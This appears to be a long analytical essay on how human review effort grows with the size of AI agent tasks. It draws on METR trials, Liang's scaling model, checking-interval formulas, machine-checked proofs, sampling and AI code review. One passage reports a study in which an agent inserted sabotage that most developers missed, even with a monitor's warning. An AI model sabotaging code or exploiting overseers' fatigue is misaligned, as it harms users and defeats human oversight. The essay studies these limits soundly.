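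The size of the gap also suggests causes other than concurrency. The top user's factor of 11.6 was 5.5 times the lowest user's 2.1, but he ran only 2.2 times as many main agents. If every agent had saved the same amount of human time, the two ratios would have been about equal. Long unattended runs could explain some of the difference, because they produce work without adding to the ten-minute windows. Even if concurrency did raise the factor, the extra tasks may have been worth less than the ones he would have done anyway.

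### When time per task stops being a useful measure

METR had earlier run randomised trials. In the first, from February to June 2025, experienced open-source developers listed tasks they planned to do on their own projects, and METR randomly allowed or forbade AI for each task. Tasks took 19 per cent longer with AI, with a confidence interval of 2 to 39 per cent.

A second trial began in August 2025, with 10 of the original developers, 47 new ones and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported the results the following February and gave its reasons for redesigning the trial.

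| Developers | Estimated change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial (early 2025) | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, returning | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second trial, new | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both intervals in the second trial include no change. METR nevertheless thought that AI had probably sped developers up more than these figures indicate, because those who expected the most from AI were the least willing to work without it. Some declined to take part, and 30 to 50 per cent of those surveyed said they held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. METR also cut pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made refusals more common.

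Using agents also made it hard for some developers to report how long a task took, because they often worked on something else while the agent ran. Suppose a developer spends 5 minutes instructing an agent, does unrelated work for the 50 minutes it runs, and then spends 5 minutes checking the result. If the task would have taken an hour by hand, the agent has saved 50 minutes of attention but no wall-clock time. Two developers who worked this way might report different times, one an hour and the other ten minutes.

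Adding up the elapsed times of parallel tasks counts the overlapping time more than once. If a developer runs three tasks at once, they might take about 75 minutes from start to finish, but their elapsed times would add up to around three hours. Recording only the developer's attention would avoid the double counting but would not show how long each result took to arrive. A trial with parallel agents therefore has to record elapsed time (T) and human attention (H) separately, for all the work a person does over a period.

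METR is considering several changes, including shorter and better-paid experiments, fixed tasks, and assigning AI by developer instead of by task, so that each person uses it for everything or nothing. Assigning it by developer would let researchers compare what people complete in a week without deciding which hour belonged to which task. But developers who refuse to work without AI would be even harder to recruit, and a trial of the same size would detect only larger effects. METR's transcript study suggests letting participants work on several issues at once, because a trial in which they work on one at a time may miss much of the time agents can save.

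### Missed errors and fatigue

*Looks Fine to Me* (2026) gives reason to doubt fan-out's assumption that every minute of checking is equally effective. Its 36 participants oversaw agents whose work sometimes contained defects that caused no visible failure. They ran tests and inspected the output, but did not obtain the evidence that would have exposed these defects. The number of defects they caught varied considerably between tasks, but their confidence hardly changed, so they could not have relied on feeling unsure to decide when to check for longer.

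Long and colleagues cite a study of more than 100 developers working with coding agents, in which 94 per cent failed to notice sabotage that an agent had inserted. Even when a monitor displayed an explicit warning, 56 per cent accepted the malicious code. Someone who divides the same attention among several agents is likely to miss more, though neither result shows how much more.

Fatigue may make this worse. Bedard, Kropp and colleagues (2026), in *When Using AI Leads to “Brain Fry”*, surveyed 1,488 workers in the United States about mental exhaustion from using or supervising AI. According to Axios' *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds* (2026), 14 per cent of those who used AI had experienced it, and the people most at risk used several tools or oversaw several agents. Financial Express' *What is AI ‘brain fry’?* reports that heavy oversight was associated with 12 per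 cent more mental fatigue and 19 per cent more information overload, and that exhausted workers made serious mistakes nearly 40 per cent more often.

These survey correlations may arise because people with more demanding jobs supervise more AI. The effect also depends on what the AI does. Workers who used it to take over repetitive tasks reported less stress, according to CBS News' *Is AI productivity prompting burnout?* Osmani says that after a few hours with too many agents, a developer accepts output without reviewing it carefully, and that this feels productive.

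Spending less time on checking would also look like a productivity gain in the figures. If the person in the 100-module example spent 1 minute checking each module instead of 4, fan-out would rise from 11 to 21 and H would fall from 11 hours to 6. But five additional missed defects would cancel that saving if each took the person an hour to find and fix later.

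## Why human effort tends to grow with the task

When the program in the example grows from 100 modules to 200, the person's hours rise from 11 to 21, because the example assumes that every module takes 6 minutes of attention. In *The Novelty Bottleneck*, Liang argues that real projects behave in much the same way. As long as a task contains decisions that only a person can make, human effort H grows in proportion to task size E. Better agents reduce the hours per decision, but H remains proportional to E.

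The paper is a preprint that Liang, its only author, developed with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Liang supplied the hypothesis and directed the work, while Claude wrote the simulation code and helped with the mathematics, literature search and drafting. Liang concedes that proportional growth is mostly an assumption of his model, not a finding. The paper is most useful as a list of the conditions required for effort to grow this way.

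### Four kinds of effort

Specification is telling the agent what to do. An agent building an online shop can infer that card numbers need validating, but not how long customers have to return goods. Liang calls a decision novel if the agent cannot infer it, and the novelty fraction ν is the share of decisions that are novel. If each novel decision takes one unit of effort to specify, specification takes ν × E. Novelty depends on the agent as well as the task, because the return period would not be novel to an agent that could read a written returns policy.

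Verification means checking the output, and a larger task has more of it. Liang assumes that the person has to inspect at least a fixed fraction of the output, which takes c_v × E. He allows that a fully trusted agent would need no inspection, but says that learning how far to trust it takes experience proportional to E. This step is weak because people can gain that experience on earlier projects.

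To estimate how often a person must correct an agent, Liang assumes that its work drifts from what the person wanted by a small random amount at each step. If the typical drift per step is σ, the drift after E steps without correction is about σ√E. It reaches the most the person will tolerate, δ, after about δ²/σ² steps, so the person has to intervene about Eσ²/δ² times in E steps. Halving the drift per step cuts the number of interventions to a quarter, but that number is still proportional to E. An agent that has misunderstood something may instead drift steadily in one direction. The number of interventions is then also proportional to E, but halving the drift per step only halves it.

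Decomposition means breaking the task into pieces that suit an agent. Liang assumes, without arguing for it, that this takes c_d × E effort. A larger task has more pieces if their size is fixed, but a person can often plan many similar pieces at once, and a lead agent can do some of the splitting.

Adding the four gives

H = νE + c_vE + c_cE + c_dE = (ν + c_v + c_c + c_d)E

where c_c is the correction effort per decision. The sum in brackets is the slope, the human effort that each extra decision adds. In the 100-module program, the slope is 6 minutes per module. The hour of planning is a fixed cost, which this formula leaves out.

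### The five assumptions

Liang states five assumptions and what he expects if each one fails.

| Assumption | If it fails |
|---|---|
| A1. Decisions are roughly independent, and each needs a similar amount of instruction | One general instruction can settle many decisions, so specification may grow more slowly than the task |
| A2. Each decision is either novel or routine, and a constant share is novel | Agents partly infer some decisions, but effort still grows in proportion |
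| A3. Checking takes effort in proportion to the output | Tests or proofs may reduce human checking to a fixed amount |
| A4. People know what they want, and the goals are theirs | People who work out what they want along the way spend more effort; an agent with its own goals needs no instructions |
| A5. The agent does not learn during the task | If novelty falls steadily as the agent works, specification may grow only as the logarithm of E |

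Given these assumptions, Liang calls the linear result "essentially bookkeeping", since the sum of four terms proportional to E is also proportional to E. The word "constant" in A2 matters more than the division into novel and routine. If an agent guesses every decision and is right 70 per cent of the time, no decision is wholly novel or wholly routine, but the person still has to supply about 30 per cent of them at every project size.

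A4 can fail even when the goal sounds complete. Liang's example is an instruction to spend $10,000 on building an app that earns $100,000 a year. Someone with no other preferences could state this goal in a sentence and check it by looking at the revenue, however much work the agents did. But most people would turn out to care whether the app was legal or would collapse after six months. Liang expects the number of such preferences to grow with the complexity of the work. This is a conjecture, and if a person cares about only a dozen things, the number would stop growing once a project was large enough to involve all of them.

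### Two simulated agents

Liang's simulation goes through a task one decision at a time. It counts 1 unit of human effort for specifying a novel decision, c_v for checking any decision, and 2 for each error the agent does not catch. It counts nothing for decomposition. The numbers are easier to follow if a unit is treated as an hour, and two of his four settings can be worked out by hand.

| | Low novelty | High capability |
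|---|---|---|
| Share of decisions that are novel | 10% | 30% |
| Agent fails on novel decisions | 70% | 30% |
| Agent fails on routine decisions | 5% | 1% |
| Failures the agent catches itself | None | 80% |
| **Hours per decision** | | |
| Specification | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Verification | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Correction | 0.23 | 0.04 |
| Total | 0.38 | 0.36 |

In the low-novelty setting, the agent makes 0.10 × 0.70 + 0.90 × 0.05 = 0.115 errors per decision, and correcting them takes 0.23 hours per decision. In the high-capability setting, it fails on 0.30 × 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.01 = 0.097 of decisions, but only one failure in five gets past its own checks, so correction takes 0.04 hours per decision. For tasks of 5,000 decisions, the simulation's averages were 0.377 in the low-novelty setting and 0.360 in the high-capability setting.

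The two agents take up about the same amount of the person's time, but for different reasons. Most of the time spent on the weaker agent goes on its errors, while 84 per cent of the time spent on the stronger one goes on specification. Even an agent that never made a mistake and needed no checking would reduce the stronger agent's total only from 0.36 hours to 0.30. In this model, the slope cannot fall below ν. If the person would spend 1 hour per decision without an agent, no agent can reduce that time by more than a factor of 1/ν, which is 3.3 when 30 per cent of decisions are novel. This limit has the same form as the one in Amdahl's law, with the share of novel decisions in place of the serial share.

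At the other extreme, a setting with 80 per cent novelty and the weaker agent gives 1.99 hours per decision. The person specifies most of the decisions, the agent gets 70 per cent of those wrong anyway, and each error takes 2 hours to fix. Anyone in that position would do better to stop using the agent, since working without it takes 1 hour per decision.

Liang also fitted a scaling exponent, the number α for which H grows as E to the power α. Across nine task sizes from 10 to 5,000 decisions, his four settings gave exponents of 0.999 to 1.004, where 1 means linear growth. The simulation's rules treat every decision the same way, so average effort has to be a constant times E, and only random draws move the fit away from 1. The exponents confirm that the program does the arithmetic correctly, but they aren't evidence of how people's hours grow with real projects. Finding that out would require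 timing people on projects of different sizes.

### Compounding errors

Errors that build up over a long task give a separate reason to expect linear growth. Like the parts of a divided task, n steps that must all be right succeed with probability qⁿ, where q is the chance of success on one step. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn this around to find the number of steps an agent can complete with a chosen probability R:

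steps = ln R/ln q

Liang uses the same formula, rounded down, to work out how often a person has to check. With R at 80 per cent, the formula gives the following.

| Success per step (q) | 100 steps all succeed | Steps between checks | Checks in 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.6% | 4 | 2,500 |
| 99% | 36.6% | 22 | 455 |
| 99.9% | 90.5% | 223 | 45 |

In Liang's formula, the interval between checks is roughly 0.22 divided by the error rate, so cutting the error rate from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent makes checks about ten times rarer. That is a faster fall than Liang describes when he writes that the frequency of checks falls only logarithmically as agents improve. He is right that growth stays linear, because at any given error rate, twice as many steps need twice as many checks.

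Checking helps only if the agent redoes the stretches that fail. About one stretch in five contains an error, so each stretch takes 1.25 attempts on average, and the person makes about 25 per cent more checks than the table shows.

### How often to check

The 80 per cent target is arbitrary, and a person who wants to minimise checks may do better to accept more failures. Suppose that a check takes the same time however long the stretch is and always finds any error, and that the agent then redoes the whole stretch. At q = 0.99, a task of 100 steps checked every 20 steps takes an average of 6.1 checks and 122 agent steps. If the person checks only at the end, the task takes an average of 2.7 checks and 273 agent steps, which is less human effort but more agent work.

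This saving disappears on longer tasks. A 500-step task checked only at the end would take an average of 152 attempts, each needing a check, whereas checking every 100 steps would take about 14 checks. The number of checks is lowest when the interval is about one divided by the error rate, here 100 steps. Much shorter tasks take little more than one check, so doubling a task from 10 steps to 20 raises the average only from 1.11 to 1.22. Beyond 100 steps, the number of checks grows in proportion to the task's length.

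*Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) builds an economic model on this kind of check. In the model, a firm can hand several consecutive steps to AI as a chain, and a worker verifies only the last output, repeating the whole chain until it succeeds. In one example, three steps take 35.4 units of time when each is assigned to the worker or the AI, whichever takes less time. Chaining all three takes 15.6 units, although the AI succeeds at the middle step only 30 per cent of the time. The chain needs about four attempts, but each one takes the worker only 4 units.

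Demirer and colleagues assume that verifying a report takes the same effort whether the AI only wrote it or also did the analysis behind it, which conflicts with A3. Their assumption is plausible if a flaw in the analysis is visible in the report. Otherwise, the worker has to read the analysis too, and the effort of checking grows with the length of the chain of AI steps. They acknowledge that a longer chain could take more effort to check, but say that chaining would still be worthwhile if the extra effort per step were small enough.

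The best interval also depends on the price of the agent's work. Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing LLMs as Agents*, derive a total cost for n steps with a check every k steps. If a perfect check costs c times as much as one agent step,

cost = (n/k)(k + c)/qᵏ

The cost is proportional to n for any fixed interval. When the cost of a check, c, is small and errors are rare, the best interval is roughly √(c / error rate), so a tenfold cut in errors makes checks only about 3.2 times rarer. As c grows, the best interval approaches 1 / error rate, and the same cut makes checks ten times rarer. A person's time usually costs far more than an agent's step, so human checking is probably closer to the second case.

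Zhao and colleagues tested the formula on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with chains of 16 arithmetic steps. The model made errors in 4.9 per cent of steps. A program checked the results, and the researchers assumed that each check took as much work as 1, 4 or 16 steps. Of the intervals tested, checking every 4, 8 and 16 steps, respectively, took the least total work, as the formula had predicted. This supports the formula for a checker that makes no mistakes and does the same amount of work on every check, which does not describe a person well.

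They also point out that if the time a check takes grows in proportion to the number of steps it covers, it is best to check after every step. Checking less often saves human effort only when a person can check 100 steps together in much less time than it takes to check them one by one. This complicates Liang's account, which counts checkpoints as though each took a fixed time but also assumes, in A3, that checking time is proportional to the output. If people have to read everything, a tenfold cut in errors reduces the number of review sessions and the time spent on corrections, but not the amount of reading.

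Finding an error can also take longer after a long stretch of agent work. For *When Should Users Check?* (2025), Zhou, Roy and colleagues watched eight people use agents for tasks such as booking travel and editing images. When the result was wrong, participants usually read the agent's log from the beginning to find the mistake, then corrected it and had the agent redo the later steps. The researchers modelled this pattern to decide when an agent should stop and ask for confirmation. In an experiment with 48 people, intermediate checks placed using the model cut completion time by 13.5 per cent compared with a single check at the end, and 81 per cent of participants preferred them.

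Leaving all checks to the end can make effort grow faster than the task if people reread the log for every error. A task twice as long has about twice as many errors, and finding each one means reading about twice as much. Checks at regular intervals prevent this by limiting how far back anyone has to read.

### Whether the error rate stays constant

These calculations assume an agent is as likely to fail on a late step as on an early one. If the error rate changes, the number of checks depends on the sum of the error rates over all the steps. An agent that became more reliable as a project went on would need checking less and less often, and human effort could grow more slowly than the task.

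Direct measurements mostly give little reason to expect this. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) analysed 10,664 runs and found that a constant chance of failure per step described the decline in success better than the alternatives in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. In the other eight, success stayed high up to some length and then dropped, and strong models were often nearly perfect before the drop. A person would have to check before each drop, which still means checking at regular intervals if the agent recovers after each check.

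Sinha and colleagues found that models' error rates rose as a task went on. They gave models a dictionary of words and numbers and asked them to keep a running total as words came in. Most models did the first addition almost perfectly, but Qwen3-32B, the best of the first group tested, got through 15 turns without a mistake less than half the time. When the researchers changed the record of earlier answers, models made more errors if the record contained more errors, and fewer if it was correct. For such a model, a person who corrects a mistake also makes later ones less likely. Past errors did not have this effect on models that reasoned before answering, and GPT-5 could do more than 2,100 additions in a single turn.

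Evidence from longer and more varied tasks is harder to interpret. METR measures a task's length by how long people need to complete it. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that a constant chance of failure for each minute of human time fitted METR's results about as well as METR's own curve. If the rate is constant, the task length at which an agent succeeds 80 per cent of the time should be about a third of the length at which it succeeds half the time, and the 99 per cent length about a seventieth. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (METR, 2025) reported that the 80 per cent lengths were between a sixth and a quarter of the 50 per cent lengths, so success fell more gradually with task length than a constant rate predicts.

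*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Ruiqi Zhao, 2026) reports that Ord has since concluded that agents' error rates decline as a task goes on. Taken at face value, curves that other researchers fitted to the same kind of data imply that the expected number of errors grows as E to a power between 0.6 and 0.9. A task 100 times as large would then need only 16 to 63 times as many checks.

Zhao shows that the curves can't support this conclusion, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks produces the same pattern. Suppose agents fail on 0.1 per cent of steps in easy tasks and 5 per cent in hard ones, with equal numbers of each. The average error rate is about 2.5 per cent at first. After 100 steps, nearly all the runs on hard tasks have failed, so the average rate among the surviving runs is only about 0.13 per cent. The average has fallen by a factor of about 19, although the rate within each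 task stayed constant. Ord had raised this possibility in a footnote to his first paper.

Running the same task more than once can separate the two explanations. If an agent's error rate is constant within each task, two runs of a one-hour task both succeed as often as one run of a two-hour task of the same difficulty per hour. If the pairs succeed more often, the error rate rises during the task, and if they succeed less often, it falls. When Zhao applied this test to METR's data, no model showed clear signs of a falling rate. For five frontier models in METR's older data, the rate appeared to rise, while in newer data the result depended on how METR had obtained the human times. The test assumes that repeated runs are independent and that longer tasks are no harder per hour, and Zhao notes that human time may simply be a loose measure of difficulty. The data therefore give no good reason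 to expect the number of checks to grow more slowly than the task.

### Between linear and constant effort

Liang claims that human effort is either bounded or linear in the size of the task, with nothing in between. The agents need at most a fixed amount of human effort if ν, c_v, c_c and c_d are all zero, but effort grows in proportion to the task if any of them is above zero. In his model, an agent that is halfway to full autonomy lowers the slope of that growth but doesn't change it to something slower, such as square-root growth.

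The claim depends on treating the four numbers as constants, but a share can keep shrinking as projects grow without ever reaching zero. If a project of E decisions contains √E novel ones, ν is 10 per cent for 100 decisions and 1 per cent for 10,000. Specification then grows as the square root of E, and so does H if the other three numbers shrink in the same way. A1 and A2 rule this out for specification because they give every decision the same probability of needing its own instruction, however large the project is. A3 does the same for checking.

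A1 is doubtful for most software. A decision to sell in only one currency settles how every module handles prices, including modules nobody has thought of yet. Liang accepts that such general decisions could make specification grow as E to a power slightly below 1, but in the same passage he says they would save only a constant factor. A constant factor would leave specification growing in proportion to E, whereas with a power of 0.7, a project 100 times as large would need only about 25 times the specification. He also accepts that an agent that learns during a task could reduce specification to logarithmic growth. He calls the absence of a middle regime "the model's sharpest prediction and the one most likely to be wrong".

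Even if all five assumptions hold, the change from constant to linear effort is gradual when measured in hours. In the example, planning is a large part of the work on a small program, so going from 10 modules to 20 raises H from 2 hours to 3, or 50 per cent. Going from 100 to 200 raises it by 91 per cent. Doubling the modules comes close to doubling the hours only for very large programs.

A formula in Liang's own paper behaves similarly. To show that a little novelty eventually dominates, he sets human effort at

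H = νE + 2(1 − ν)log₂E + 0.05E

where the middle term is the effort on routine decisions, which he assumes grows very slowly. With 1 per cent novelty, 100 decisions take 19 units of effort and 2,000 decisions take 142. The task is 20 times as large, but the effort is only 7.4 times as large. Someone who measured projects in this range would conclude that effort grows roughly as E to the power 0.67, although the formula becomes linear in the long run. Liang says that with no novelty at all, effort per decision falls to zero. In fact the last term, for checking, keeps it above 0.05.

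### Slope and shape

The slope is how much human effort each extra unit of work adds, and the shape is whether that amount stays the same as the task grows. The two are easy to confuse because a change in either can reduce the effort today's project takes. In another of Liang's simulations, an agent that could infer 99 per cent of what the person wanted cut the effort per decision from 1.05 to 0.06, a factor of 17, but total effort still grew linearly with the task.

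For most people, reducing the slope of human effort against project size is worth more than making the curve flatten as projects grow. Suppose a firm's usual project takes 100 hours of human effort, and effort grows linearly with project size. The firm can choose an agent that cuts the slope to a tenth, or one that leaves the usual project at 100 hours but makes effort grow as the square root of size.

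| Project size | A tenth of the slope | Square-root growth |
|---|---|---|
| Usual | 10 hours | 100 hours |
| 4 times | 40 hours | 200 hours |
| 25 times | 250 hours | 500 hours |
| 100 times | 1,000 hours | 1,000 hours |
| 400 times | 4,000 hours | 2,000 hours |

The lower slope is better for every project up to 100 times the usual size. Liang calls a tenfold cut in the slope enormous by historical standards. By his formula, though, an agent can achieve it only where ν, the share of decisions that are novel, is at most 10 per cent. Written conventions and style guides can help bring ν down to that level, because they record decisions that a person would otherwise have to explain each time.

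The shape of the relationship between human effort and the amount of work matters more when agents' work grows by a factor of thousands. A firm that gives its agents 1,000 times as much work needs about 32 times as many human hours if effort grows with the square root of the work, but 1,000 times as many if it grows linearly and the slope (the human effort per unit of work) doesn't fall. A falling slope can also hide linear growth. If agents halve the human effort per decision every year while projects double in size, the hours per project stay the same, and someone comparing projects from different years might conclude that effort no longer depends on size.

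The port of Bun suggests that human effort grows slowly with the size of the task when existing code and tests already specify the work. But a single project can't show the shape of that growth. Finding out whether a port twice as large would have taken Sumner twice as many hours would require a second project of a different size, with the same agents and a similar share of novel decisions.

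## When human effort can grow more slowly than the task

Human effort H grows more slowly than task size E if each unit of a person's attention settles more decisions as the task gets larger. Tests, general rules and random samples can allow this, but H still grows as fast as its fastest-growing part. If tests replaced the 4 minutes of checking per module in the earlier example, 100 modules would need 4.3 hours of the person's time instead of 11, and 200 modules would need 7.7 hours instead of 21. Growth would still be linear, because the person would spend 2 minutes specifying and correcting each extra module.

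### Proofs that nobody has to read

Machine-checked mathematics comes closest to removing human checking. Lean is a programming language in which mathematicians write definitions, theorems and proofs. A small program called the kernel checks every step, so nobody has to read a proof that passes. A person still has to read the theorem's statement and decide whether it expresses the intended claim.

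*An AI-Assisted Formalization of the Poincaré Conjecture* (Zhang, Delaval and colleagues, 2026) describes how agents wrote a Lean proof of a theorem about three-dimensional spaces. The proof ran to about 3.2 million lines. The main phase took slightly more than two weeks, and AI subscriptions and servers cost about $25,000. Mathematicians reviewed about 90 intermediate statements, called milestones, or roughly one for every 35,000 lines.

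The milestones mattered mostly for directing the agents. A reader can tell what the finished proof establishes from the final statement alone, which the team wrote using definitions from Mathlib, Lean's community library. But agents had done poorly without milestones. In the months before September, the team gave them broad tasks, such as formalising a chapter of a book, and reviewed the code afterwards. The agents produced roughly 500,000 lines, but the team found progress hard to judge and started again. With milestones, agents could work on separate parts in parallel, and people could see which part was stuck.

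People also had to help with the mathematics. At one point the agents needed a theorem about a small region of a space, but the available theorem covered only complete spaces, so a mathematician worked out the missing argument. Zhang and colleagues list the cost of models and servers but not the hours people worked. Three engineers working ten hours a day for 15 days would have worked 450 hours, not counting the mathematicians' time or about four months of preparation.

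In September 2026, Anthropic announced a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that its agents wrote largely on their own over 11 days. The proof has about 13 million lines, but the theorem fits on one: no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Someone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true reads the same line however long the proof is, so the effort of checking stays constant for them.

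Most statements depend on definitions, and a proof can be valid while a definition is wrong. *Lean Atlas* (Yanahama and Sannai, 2026) gives the example of 3/2 = 1, which Lean accepts if it treats the numbers as whole numbers and rounds down. The paper's tool lists what a person must read to be sure of a theorem's meaning. It keeps whatever the statement or its definitions depend on and leaves out anything that only the proof uses. For one theorem in analysis, this cut the list from 1,963 items to 5. The average reduction was 94 to 99 per cent in three projects consisting mostly of proofs, but only 27 per cent in a cryptography project consisting mostly of definitions. These figures count items, not reading time. Business software is probably closer to the cryptography project, because much of the work is defining what the program should do.

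The clarity of the source also affects how much people have to review. In *Just Type It in Isabelle!* (2026), agents used a proof assistant similar to Lean to formalise two proofs, one written by a person and one by an AI. The formalisations were similar in length and cost $139 and $140 in model use, but the AI-written proof needed more rounds of human review.

Relying on a proof checker also means trusting that it works correctly. The security firm Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a bug that let Lean 4.33.1 display a bogus short proof of the theorem as checked. Lean's developers have since fixed the bug. Zhang and colleagues also ran their proof through a second, independently written kernel, which reduces the risk from such bugs without giving people more to read.

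### Tests and the decisions inside them

Most software has tests instead of proofs, and a test covers only the cases its author thought of. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) examined 1,030 agent runs on security-focused tasks and confirmed 170 silent failures (17 per cent), in which code passed its tests but did not meet the security requirements. Security tasks are a hard case, so this rate is not typical of software.

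Liang accounts for automatic checks with a number v, the degree to which a computer can verify the output:

H/E = ν(1 − 0.8v) + 0.05(1 − v) + 0.02

With 30 per cent novelty, human effort per decision falls from 0.37 with no automatic checks to 0.08 with perfect ones. In the formula, a higher v also shrinks the novelty term, which conflicts with Liang's statement that verification doesn't reduce the effort of specification. There is a reason for the term to shrink, since an agent that doesn't know how long customers have to return goods can try 14 days, fail a test, and try 30. But this works only because someone has already put the answer in the test.

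Tests therefore save the most human effort when they already exist, as they did for the port of Bun. For a new program, somebody has to decide what each module should do, in a specification or a test. An agent can write the tests, but if it has misunderstood the requirement, its tests may contain the same mistake.

### One rule for many decisions

A style guide can settle thousands of decisions at once, but exceptions limit how much effort it saves. Suppose that in the 100-module program, a guide takes 20 minutes to write and removes 80 per cent of the specification. The person then spends 40 minutes on specification instead of 100. For 1,000 modules, they spend 220 minutes instead of 1,000. Specification time still grows linearly unless exceptions become rarer as the program grows.

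Human effort can grow more slowly than the task when a person stops halfway down a hierarchy of decisions. Suppose each decision leads to ten more detailed ones, so that one choice at the top leads to 10, then 100, then 1,000 and finally 10,000. A person who makes all but the last 10,000 makes 1,111 decisions. In a project ten times as large, the same person would make 11,111, so growth is still linear. A person who stops halfway down, at the level of 100, makes only 111. In a project 100 times as large, stopping halfway would mean 1,111 decisions, about ten times as many, so the number grows with the square root of the project's size.

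Human effort can therefore grow with the square root of the task only if agents take over more levels as projects get larger. If agents can handle only the bottom level regardless of project size, general instructions reduce human effort by only a constant factor.

Rules have to be precise as well as general. "Formalise this chapter" covers a lot of work, but it gave Zhang's team no clear way to tell when the work was finished. The milestones that replaced such tasks specified definitions, assumptions and conclusions exactly. Agents reported difficulties with a milestone but could not change its statement. When people corrected a statement, only the work that depended on it had to stop.

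### Learning during the task

An agent that learned from each answer would need less guidance as it went on. If the chance that it needs help with decision number t is 1/t, the expected number of requests over the whole task is

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/E ≈ ln E + 0.58

This comes to 5.2 requests for 100 decisions, 9.8 for 10,000 and 14.4 for a million. Doubling the number of decisions adds only about 0.7 requests. The rate would be 1/t, for example, if decisions came in random order and an agent needed help only with those harder than any it had met before, because the chance that decision t is the hardest so far is 1/t.

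Slower learning would still help. If the need for guidance fell as 1/√t, the total number of requests would be about 2√E, or roughly 200 for 10,000 decisions. But requests would again grow linearly if a small share of decisions always needed a person, regardless of experience. If that share were 1 per cent, added to the 1/t rate, 10,000 decisions would take about 110 requests and a million about 10,014.

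Liang regards learning within a task as the most likely way for his model to fail, but wrote in March 2026 that no current system had shown this kind of decline. Agents could add corrections to their context, but they did not update their weights, the numbers that store what a model learned in training. People have since found ways to preserve lessons in writing. *EconCSLib* (2026), a system for formalising economics papers, maintains lessons that agents share across papers, and the Isabelle project produced an improved guide for future agents. Such notes can make the next project easier, but they aren't evidence that requests for help fall as 1/t within a single project.

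Even an agent that learned this quickly would reduce only the effort a person spends on specification. The person would still have to check whether the agent had learned the right thing.

### How many items to inspect

A random sample can show that faults are rare without anyone reading every item. If 1 per cent of items are faulty, the chance that 299 randomly chosen items are all faultless is 0.99²⁹⁹, or just under 5 per cent. Finding no fault in 299 items therefore gives 95 per cent confidence that fewer than 1 per cent of the whole lot are faulty. The same sample size is enough whether the lot contains 10,000 items or a million.

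Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026) relied on this property of samples in *From Human-Centric to Agentic Code Review*. They studied 1.02 million pull requests (proposed changes to a program's code) and had a language model sort them by purpose. To check the model's labels, they sorted 384 of the pull requests by hand, enough to estimate a percentage to within 5 points with 95 per cent confidence. That precision suits a statistical study, but a 5-point margin on 1.02 million pull requests amounts to 51,000 of them.

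If even a handful of faults in the whole lot would be unacceptable, sampling reduces the effort far less. Suppose a lot contains five faulty items and a person inspects a share f of it. The chance of missing all five is about (1 − f)⁵, so the person must inspect about 45 per cent of the lot to bring that chance down to 5 per cent. A lot ten times as large needs ten times as much inspection, because the required share stays the same. The middle column of the table shows an intermediate requirement, in which the acceptable number of faults grows as the square root of the lot size.

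| Items | Show that under 1% are faulty | Show that fewer than √E are faulty | Find at least one of five faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 299 | 299 | About 4,500 |
| 100,000 | 299 | 946 | About 45,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 299 | 2,995 | About 450,000 |

Checking the same work can therefore take constant, square-root or linear effort, depending on which failures matter. A shop might accept spelling mistakes in 1 per cent of its product descriptions, but not five modules that reveal customers' card details. Finding one of the five would not make the program safe, and to have a 95 per cent chance of finding them all, a person would have to inspect about 99 per cent of the modules.

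The shop can reduce this work if it knows where the serious faults could be. If only the payment modules can reveal card details, a person can inspect every one of them and only a sample of the rest. Effort then grows with the number of payment modules, which may grow more slowly than the program.

These figures assume that the inspector recognises every fault. Someone who recognises only half of them needs 598 items instead of 299 for the same assurance about the 1 per cent rate. No sample is large enough to reveal a kind of fault that the inspector never recognises. Inspecting sampled modules one at a time also misses faults that appear only when modules work together.

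### Agents that review agents

AI reviewers can read everything, so people don't have to choose between sampling the work and reading it in full. Their use has grown quickly. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) identified 2.83 million pull requests written by agents and found at least one AI review on 8.8 per cent of them. In most of these cases, the same product wrote and reviewed the pull request.

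Zhong and colleagues followed 207 open-source projects as code review moved from humans to language models that wrote comments, and then to agents that could also search the project and run tools. They divided the time from opening a pull request to the final decision by the size of the change.

| How projects adopted AI review | Share of projects | Days per 1,000 lines before AI | Days per 1,000 lines with agents |
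|---|---|---|---|
| Gradually | 46% | 8.5 | 6.0 |
| Rapidly, once agents arrived | 32% | 10.4 | 5.9 |
| Rapidly, with earlier language models | 22% | 5.4 | 5.3 (no significant change) |

These figures measure wall-clock time, not human effort. Dividing by the number of lines may also exaggerate the improvement, because agents tended to review larger changes in the groups that became faster. People did seem to do less, though. When an agent started the review or several agents took part, agents took over the inspection in 75 to 95 per cent of pull requests, and a person typically added one short comment. In one case, the person could not reproduce the bug but thought the change looked reasonable, and the project accepted it.

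The faster reviews were no better by the study's measure of quality, but that measure did not count defects. Zhong and colleagues looked for warning signs in the review process, such as very large changes or missing descriptions. They found at least one in 69 to 76 per cent of reviews by people alone and in 78 to 94 per cent of those involving AI. Most of the difference came from a rule that flags an author if the same reviewer handles at least half of their pull requests. A project that assigns one AI reviewer to every change triggers this rule automatically, so the difference is weak evidence about whether more bugs got through.

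*AI Agents and Prompt Engineering in Econometric Coding* (Galiani, López and Sosa, 2026) measured errors directly by giving six models 40 statistical tasks in three programming languages. When the models could run and revise their code, their success rate rose from 84 to 97 per cent. This removed almost all of the failures in which a script does not run or leaves out a result, but only about half of those in which it runs and returns a wrong value.

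The remaining 3 per cent of scripts failed, mostly silently, so roughly one script in 30 to 60 ran normally but gave a wrong answer. A researcher who needed every answer to be right would still have to check every script, and would find nothing wrong in nearly all of them. The agents checked their own work in this study, and an independent reviewer might catch more errors.

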